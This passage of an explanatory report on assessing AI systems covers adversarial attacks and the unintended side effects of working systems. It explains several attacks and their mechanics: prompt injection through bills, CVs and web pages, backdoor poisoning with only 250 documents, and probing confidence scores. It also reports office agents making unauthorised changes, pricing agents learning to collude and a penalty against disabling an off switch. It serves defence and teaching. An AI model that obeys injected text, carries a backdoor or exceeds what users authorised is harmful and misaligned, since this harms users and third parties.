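Two of the examples above could fall outside Article 15. The Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles. Its definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the article might not cover a benefits calculator with a mistake in a hand-written rule.

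## Deliberate attacks on AI systems

An attack on an AI system involves an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is whatever is worth attacking, which for Lin and colleagues includes the model, the data, the computers the system runs on and the functions it performs. The adversary can be a criminal, a foreign state or a malicious employee. A vulnerability can still do harm without an adversary, but only as a functional failure.

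Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle small car damage claims. Customers upload photographs and a repair bill, and the system pays up to €5,000 without human approval. An attack damages confidentiality if a stranger gets the system to reveal other customers' addresses. It damages integrity if a fraudster gets the system to pay for damage that never happened. It damages availability if someone floods the system with requests that take unusually long to process, so honest customers have to wait.

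### What the French definition leaves out

In *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of its vulnerabilities and of the measures that protect confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. Vulnerabilities can lie in single components, in the system's architecture, or in its connections to an organisation's other computers. The definition also covers training, because tampering with the training data can alter the finished model. It explicitly excludes wrong results, poor performance and hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), which ANSSI classifies under safety.

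If the insurer's system mistakes a shadow for a dent and pays, that is a safety problem under this definition, but if a fraudster added the shadow to the photograph, it is a cybersecurity problem. The payment is the same either way, so the insurer has to find out where the shadow came from before it knows which team should deal with it.

ANSSI also describes three failures that nobody causes on purpose but that help an attacker later:

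- A model that sorts documents by sensitivity mislabels a secret one, which then gets too little protection.
- A coding assistant writes insecure code, and someone exploits it after the company has put it to use.
- A model that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules writes rules that let intruders in.

The agency deals with failures like these only as far as they affect cybersecurity.

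### The main classes of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. In its current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. Like ANSSI, they leave out inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. Five classes cover most of the taxonomy:

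| Class | What the attacker interferes with | Stage | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The examples from which the model learns | Training | A fraud ring sends in slightly inflated bills for years, and the model learns to accept them |
| Manipulated inputs | The input the model has to judge | Use | A fraudster edits a photograph to show damage |
| Prompt injection | Content that the system reads while it works | Use | A repair bill contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the claim |
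| Extraction | Nothing, since the attacker only sends queries | Use | A stranger's queries bring out customers' data |
| Supply-chain compromise | A part that comes from an outside supplier | Before use | The model that the insurer downloaded contains a hidden weakness |

Data poisoning can make a model worse in general or plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Large language models are exposed to poisoning because their developers collect text from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself. Someone who later gains control of one of those sites can change the data that new models are trained on.

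Some attackers manipulate a model's inputs without changing the model itself. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign recognition with stickers. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to claim unemployment benefits by fooling its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Another group of researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had trouble classifying, and identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring images.

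Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the material to be processed as one text, so an instruction inside the material can take effect. The attacker is usually a third party, and the victim is often the person using the system. Jailbreaking, in which users get a model to bypass its restrictions, involves similar techniques, but these users usually want to misuse the model.

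Extraction can target the training data or the model. An attacker may try to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, or to recover the record itself. Hoffmann mentions an investigation that got ChatGPT to reveal training data, including phone numbers and home addresses. An attacker who copies a model can practise on the copy without anyone noticing and then attack the original, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

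Supply-chain attacks enter through software libraries, plug-ins or models that someone else trained. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in a model can survive further training by the buyer, even safety training. A buyer's programmers can read open-source code, but they cannot tell what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers that make it up.

One attack can belong to several classes. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant consults manuals and suppliers' notices. An adversary tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts it, straining neighbouring parts of the grid. The attack is a supply-chain compromise and may also be a prompt injection or data poisoning.

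NIST's scheme also has overlaps. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that the scheme lists model poisoning under three separate numbers, depending on the attacker's goal and the type of system. The guide sorts attacks by technique instead and lists eleven. Where an attacker could get in matters more to a defender than how the attack is labelled.

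### Why the average is the wrong measure

Because an adversary chooses the inputs, the average loss is no longer a useful measure of risk. What matters is the largest loss that the adversary can bring about:

*R*ₐ = max *L*(*x*), for all *x* in *A*

*A* is the set of inputs that the adversary can produce, and *L*(*x*) is the loss from input *x*, as before. The formula omits the probability *p*(*x*) because it no longer matters how rarely an input comes up by chance.

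Suppose a flaw makes the insurer's system pay €5,000, whatever the photographs show, when nine digits on the repair bill have certain values. One random bill in a billion has these digits. If the insurer tests the system on 10 million random claims, there is a 99% chance that none of them triggers the flaw. With 10,000 honest claims a day, the flaw would come up about once in 270 years and cost an average of five cents a day. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, and an ordinary risk calculation would not justify looking for it.

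Once a fraudster knows the nine digits, the next fraudulent bill is certain to contain them. Twenty such bills a day cost the insurer €100,000.

| | Honest customers | A fraudster who knows the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim triggers it | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |
| Claims per day | 10,000 | 20 |
| Expected loss per day | €0.05 | €100,000 |

Guessing a nine-digit number could take a billion attempts. But if the system displays a confidence score that rises with every correct digit, an attacker can work out one digit at a time, with at most ten attempts for each and 90 in total. Real models often give this kind of feedback, because their scores change gradually as the input changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques for fooling a classifier without access to its internals typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hiding the score makes the search harder but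 does not stop it, because some techniques need only the final decision.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer therefore protects against accidents more than against attackers.

The worst case across all conceivable attacks is always terrible, and a company that planned for it would never use an AI system. The set *A* therefore has to be limited to what a realistic adversary could do with the resources they would be willing to spend. The insurer can also reduce the worst-case loss without changing the model. If it pays each customer at most twice a year without human review, a fraudster needs a new identity for every €10,000.

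Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models built only for accuracy tend to be easier to attack, while models hardened against it may be less accurate on average. The insurer may have to accept more mistakes on honest claims in return for fewer successful frauds.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Attackers adapt to defences, unlike natural hazards such as heavy rain. Researchers have repeatedly defeated published methods of protecting models against manipulated inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting such inputs, and that another team defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each. Most of those defences had appeared effective against existing attacks.

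Having few recorded attacks is also weak evidence of safety. Hoffmann found that most attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, took place in experiments and hurt nobody. Attacks may be difficult, or criminals may not yet have found them worth the trouble. Their interest has since grown. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing prompt injection tools against AI agents. A month earlier, Constantin (2026) had described in *AI agent security* how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

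An insurer that has had no attacks in three years may have good defences, or it may not have been worth attacking while its limit for automatic payments was €200. Its record is very weak evidence of how safe it will be once it raises the limit to €5,000.

### How few documents can poison a model

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison. To poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

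Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents in the training data. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They trained each size on an amount of text suited to it, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each collection of text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. They ran every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

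The researchers gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the resulting text, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

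The team found the same pattern when it trained existing models further. It taught one model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor.

These results concern simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. If a filter removes 99 of every 100 poisoned documents, the attacker must plant 25,000 for 250 to get through.

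Eight months earlier, ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, had stated that poisoning a training database requires significant effort. The experiment weakens that claim with regard to the amount of data needed, but it does not show how hard the rest of the attack would be.

### Can anyone fully prevent prompt injection?

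David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection attacks completely.

The comparison in the title is with an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving instructions to a database. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL instruction, the visitor can add instructions of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the visitor's text separately, marked as data, so the database never carries it out. This works because a database treats instructions and data differently.

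A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The applicant has hidden a command in the CV for the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the CV as data and by training the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions. Neither measure creates a firm boundary between instructions and data, because the model still processes everything in the same way.

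NIST's taxonomy also reports that existing defences do not give full protection. Official advice has since addressed AI agents, where an injected instruction can lead to actions as well as text. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 cybersecurity authorities from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint guide to adopting agents.

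Partial protection has limited value against an attacker who can keep trying. If each injected instruction has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who sends 500 variants has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

In July 2025, an intruder added instructions to the public code of Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, to make it delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered code in an official release. The attack combined a supply-chain compromise with injected instructions. Amazon found that a syntax error by the attacker had kept the code from running. It reported no damage to customers and replaced the release.

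Attackers can get malicious instructions past an AI system's filters by encrypting them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a demonstration by Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Utevsky put encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's chats to an outside address. The filters had checked only the page's original text, in which the instructions were still encrypted. Musk's company learned of the flaw in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data in August.

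### Assessing a system against an adversary

The insurer starts with threat modelling, listing what it wants to protect, who might attack it, what they could gain and where they could get in. For a system that uses a language model, it is especially useful to ask who can write text that the model will read. At the insurer, this includes every customer and every garage that issues a bill. David C suggests assuming that an attacker who injects a prompt can do anything the model's tools allow. If the model can look up any customer's file, any garage might be able to do the same by injecting a prompt.

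In penetration testing, specialists attack the real system with its owner's permission. They should also test the ordinary computers around the model, because a thief who can log in to the insurer's server doesn't need to fool the model. ANSSI warns that AI systems face the same threats as other software and calls an attack on the hosting infrastructure plausible and critical.

In adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, testers look for photographs, bills or questions that make the model do what it should not. They should know which defences are in place and design their attacks to get around them, since a real attacker will adapt too. Public test sets can provide a starting point. One, AgentDojo, measures how often instructions hidden in a tool's results can hijack an AI agent. A system can do well on such a set and still fail against an attack that the set does not include.

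Finding no successful attacks is weaker evidence of a system's safety than finding no errors in ordinary testing. The rule of three does not apply to 3,000 failed attacks, because the next attacker will not pick an attack at random from the same collection. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations can miss vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck would find. Reporting the testers' effort is therefore more informative than reporting the number of attempts. For example, "Three experienced testers with full access found nothing in four weeks" gives a reader some idea of how hard the system is to break.

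### Safeguards

The most reliable way to limit the damage is to give the system few powers, which security engineers call least privilege. David C passes on the rule that when a language model processes text from someone, its powers should drop to those of that person. While the insurer's model reads a garage's bill, it should be able to do only what the garage may do, such as submit an amount for one claim. Ordinary software should enforce this limit, because an attacker's text can get a model to ignore a rule but can't get past a program that refuses access whatever the text says.

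Provenance checks show where data and models come from. The publisher of a dataset or model can post a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum that lets the buyer detect whether someone has changed the file. A match shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so the check will not detect poisoned documents that were already in the publisher's copy.

Isolation limits how far an attack can spread. The insurer can have one model read customers' documents without access to any tools, and pass only a few fixed fields, such as the date and the amount, to the payment system. The text of an instruction hidden in the bill then can't reach the payment system. The instruction could still make the first model report a false amount, so the insurer also needs to compare the amount with usual repair costs.

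Some attacks will succeed, so the system should be able to withstand them. Hoffmann advises developers to assume that attackers will compromise parts of the system, and to avoid basing important decisions on a single input. For example, a payment could require the photographs, the bill and the garage's records to agree. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for power grids and other critical infrastructure. This includes narrow permissions, isolation, human approval for important actions and a way to undo them. ANSSI adds that an organisation should be able to carry on without its AI systems.

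Human approval is the weakest of these measures when people are busy. In the electricity example, the operator had the authority to reject the recommendation but accepted it because it looked like normal procedure. Approval works better for rare, high-stakes actions than for hundreds of small ones a day.

Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, and David C recommends watching for the failed tool calls these attempts cause. In the example of the nine digits, up to 90 nearly identical bills from one customer should have raised an alarm.

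Developers can also harden the model itself. In adversarial training, they create manipulated inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This is one of the few defences against manipulated inputs that has held up under attack, but it requires a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, developers can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result. The proof does not cover larger changes.

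### Why patches work poorly for models

When someone finds a security flaw in ordinary software, the developer can usually correct the faulty code and release an update. Hoffmann gives several reasons why patching works less well for machine learning models. An effective patch may not exist, or it may cost too much. A patch can also introduce new security problems or reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It may stop one attack but leave the model open to others of the same class.

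Attacks on AI models are hard to fix because of how models work. A model follows a hidden instruction through the same ability that makes it useful, so developers have no faulty line of code to remove. They can train the model to refuse a known attack, but this changes parameters that also affect other behaviour. If they block the wording of the attack, attackers can keep rephrasing it. If the training data was poisoned, developers may have to find the bad documents and retrain the model from the beginning.

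Developers can still patch the software around a model in the usual way. Amazon could replace its faulty release because the malicious instructions were in the code, not the model. For Grok, blocking data transfers to unknown addresses would limit the leak even if the model kept following hidden instructions. Companies should therefore ask suppliers what they can change outside the model, and how quickly.

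### Cybersecurity duties in EU law

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components or inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. An injected instruction is an input designed to cause mistakes, although the article does not mention prompt injection.

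The insurer's system would probably not fall under this article, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not settling car claims. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. As adopted, its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, choose secure default settings, keep a list of software components and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Medical devices and most cars are exempt because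 they have their own rules.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Makers of ordinary software can fix known vulnerabilities before sale, but no supplier can fully remove the known weakness of prompt injection from a language model. A supplier could argue that the vulnerability is not exploitable in its product because the model has no access to anything valuable. Limiting the model's access, known as least privilege, would then be a legal defence as well as a technical one. Courts and regulators have not yet settled whether that argument is enough.

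## Side effects of systems that work as intended

A side effect is an unwanted effect of a system that works as intended, but the term has two senses. In machine learning, it means a disturbance an agent causes in parts of its surroundings that its goal does not mention, as when a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room. In AI policy, it means a harmful change that a working product causes in workplaces, markets or habits, as when the hospital nurses checked on quiet patients less often.

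### What a goal leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The designers can subtract points for a broken vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot can do great damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

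The paper therefore suggests a general penalty for changing the environment. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, so a penalty that works for a cleaning robot may also work for a painting robot. Random changes are also more likely to be bad than good, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The difficulty is defining "change" so that a program can calculate it.

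### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure change by the options it destroys. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the present state of the world with a baseline, such as the state in which the robot started:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the present state, *s′* is the baseline, and the sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S* of possible states. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the robot can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it cannot. The penalty *d* is then the share of all states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. At each step the robot receives *r* − β · *d*, where *r* is the task reward and β sets the weight of the penalty.

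Suppose a room is four squares wide and three squares deep. A robot stands at the left end of the middle row, with a crate on the next square and the goal on the square after that. The last square in the row is empty and has the wall behind it. The robot can push the crate but not pull it, and it loses one point for each move. It can reach the goal in two moves by pushing the crate ahead of it until the crate touches the wall, or in four moves by going around the crate.

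The robot and the crate can stand in 12 × 11 = 132 arrangements, and at the start the robot can reach all of them. Once the crate touches the right-hand wall, the robot can't get behind it to push it back. It can only slide the crate along the wall into a corner. That leaves three squares for the crate and 11 for the robot, or 33 arrangements. The robot can no longer reach 99 of the 132 arrangements, so *d* = 0.75.

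| Route | Moves | Arrangements still possible | *d* | Total cost if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the crate | 2 | 33 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Walk round it | 4 | 132 | 0 | 4 |

Without a penalty the robot pushes the crate. With any β above about 2.7, it walks round.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the crate ends up against the wall or in a corner, so a robot that has to move the crate has no reason to avoid the corner. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.75 for the wall and 0.92 for the corner. Krakovna and colleagues tried both measures on a similar puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which the shortest route pushes a box into a corner. Agents with the simpler measure took that route, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer one that left the box where they could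 still move it.

### The choice of baseline

A poor baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two conveyor belts. On the first, in a sushi restaurant, a customer is about to eat a dish at the end of the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish away, because eating it is irreversible and the penalty applies no matter who causes the change. On the second belt, a vase is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

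The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then projecting both versions forward to include delayed effects. But doing nothing is not always harmless. If a program driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty by comparison.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of counting the states it can reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses this penalty:

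Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best score the agent could still expect on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve these goals as well as losses, so an agent is penalized for disabling its own off switch, which makes it better able to achieve almost any goal.

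Turner and colleagues tested the methods in five small grid worlds. Their full method produced the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability as first published failed in two. They attribute these failures to its baseline and how it treats gains, and expect that relative reachability would also pass if it made the same choices as their method. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

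These methods remain far from everyday use. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. The small room has 17,424 pairs, and a real office would have far more than any computer could check. Measuring lost options also misses some harms. An agent that reads someone's private letters and puts them back has violated that person's privacy, even though every arrangement of the room can still be reached.

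### Side effects of office agents

For agents that work with email and calendars, researchers can list the changes the user has allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks and counts every other change as collateral damage. For example, a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also adds a comment to an internal repair ticket. The researchers ran 11 language models from early 2026 on every task. The agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. About half of the runs with such changes affected someone outside the organisation.

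Of the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this figure overstates side effects because it includes some functional failures. In 45 tasks the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject. The agents had been told to ask in such cases, so guessing was a functional failure. Every run of these tasks still counted as a success, because the tasks had no goal that an agent could fail to meet. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of side effects.

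Completion rates did not show how often models made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. The benchmark counts these changes without weighting them by damage, so a needless comment on a ticket counts as much as cancelling a whole series of meetings.

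### Integration harm

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing side effects is only a substitute for penalizing what people care about, harm to others. An agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Assessing the side effects of a product in use therefore means looking at who they harm.

Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for harm that arises when an organisation puts a working AI system into a setting that does not suit it. Hoffmann gives three main cases.

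Starbucks used an algorithm to assign shifts based on how many customers it predicted for each store, which saved the company money by matching staff to demand. Employees' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely, so they struggled to budget or plan their lives outside work. Hoffmann thinks Starbucks probably didn't mean to cause hardship. The case shows how the harm came about, but not how much more erratic the schedules were than those a human manager would have written.

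Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that over the next six years the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the level before deployment. Officers set out later for emergency calls, arrived later and were less likely to arrest anyone. If each dispatch occupied two officers for half an hour, 70 dispatches would take up 70 hours a day that officers could not spend on emergency calls. The dispatches would take up this time even if every alert were correct, although false alerts would add a functional failure to the side effect.

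Amazon's search engine ranks products by popularity and relevance. An audit found that for popular searches about vaccines, it placed products with misinformation, such as books of conspiracy theories, above products that corrected it. Customers who had looked at products with misinformation then saw more of them on their home page. An audit like this can't show how many customers believed what they read or refused a vaccine because of it.

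### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas when an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies how doctors perform without this help once they have become used to it.

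Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

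This is good evidence that detection fell, but weaker evidence that AI caused the fall. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as would be expected if those rates were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and describes it as an early signal.

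A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
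|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Both studies may be right, since the Polish doctors still had AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and the effect may fade once doctors stop. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

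The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than using AI, though *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls the result reassuring. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then testing both groups without it, would provide stronger evidence.

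### Pricing programs that stop competing

Many sellers let software set their prices, with the sole aim of raising the seller's own profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which such programs compete. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much profit each action brings in each situation. They could observe each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. The economists measured the result as a profit gain:

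Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N is the profit under normal competition, and π_M is the profit if the sellers acted together as a monopoly. If competition would bring €100 and monopoly €200, a profit of €180 gives Δ = 0.8. With two sellers, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the economists forced one program to undercut the other. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, as human cartels do to keep their members from undercutting one another.

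Because the economists controlled the whole market, they could be confident that the programs' learning caused the high prices. The same may not happen in real markets, which have more sellers and changing costs. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose only at stations with competitors. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only when both appeared to have adopted the software. If the software had only made stations more efficient, a single adopter should have gained too. The study uses real prices, but its causal claim is weaker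 than the simulation's because owners chose whether to adopt and the researchers may have misidentified some adopters.

Each pricing program may work as intended for its owner while customers pay more. The harm comes from how the programs interact, so nobody could find it by testing one alone. Some writers classify such harms as structural or systemic risks.

### The world with the system and the world without it

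The size of a side effect is a difference:

effect = *Y*(with the system) − *Y*(without the system)

*Y* can be any outcome that matters, such as the time police take to answer an emergency call. Testing the system alone doesn't show what *Y* is with the system in use or what it would be without it. Starbucks could have checked its forecasts of customer numbers for years and found them excellent without learning anything about its employees' lives. Nobody can observe the same store with and without the system at the same time, so assessors have to estimate the value they can't see.

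In the Polish study, the measured benefit of AI depends on that estimate. After the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so AI seems to add about three percentage points. But before its introduction the rate was 28.4%, higher than in either group. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups were already used to it. If the change in patients explains the fall, however, the old rate is the wrong comparison and the benefit is real.

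### Impact assessments before deployment

An impact assessment has to forecast whom a planned system would affect and how, because there are no outcomes to compare before deployment. Hoffmann recommends that organisations do an assessment for each use, consult the people affected, and change the design or abandon the plan if necessary. Starbucks could have asked employees how a shift change at two days' notice would affect them.

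Older methods of software risk assessment are of limited help because they mostly cover risks to the organisation that develops the software, as Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) found in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*. One list of 12 risks included only one to users, society or the environment, and another list of 64 included only two to users. Tan and colleagues add questions about a system's setting, such as how many people it affects, whether it increases an organisation's power over them, and whether they can opt out. Starbucks employees, for example, can't opt out of the schedule, whereas a customer who dislikes a chatbot may be able to ask for a human.

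Tan and colleagues distinguish risks that come directly from how a system is designed and built from those that follow when it interacts with the world. They suggest that assessors can exclude a risk of the second kind if the system lacks the weakness that would lead to it. This saves work, but assessors who look only for technical weaknesses may miss serious harms from systems that have none. Tan and colleagues partly guard against this by treating the intended use as a source of risk in itself.

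An impact assessment can identify only the harms that the people writing it think of. Tan and colleagues also warn that assessments may concentrate on harms that are easy to measure. Bias in a system's output, for example, is easier to measure than the effect of irregular hours on family life.

### Staged rollouts

An organisation can measure a system's side effects by introducing it in some places before others. Suppose a supermarket chain with 40 shops wants to use scheduling software. It picks 20 shops at random to start in March, and the others wait. In the quarter before, 10% of employees left in each group. In the first quarter with the software, 16% leave in the shops that use it and 13% in the others.

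| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops with the software | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Shops without it | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

Employee turnover rose by six points in the shops with the software, but it also rose by three points in the shops without it, perhaps because a competitor was hiring. The best estimate of the software's effect is therefore three points, not six. With 500 employees in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. If the pattern continued for a year, the evidence would be much stronger.

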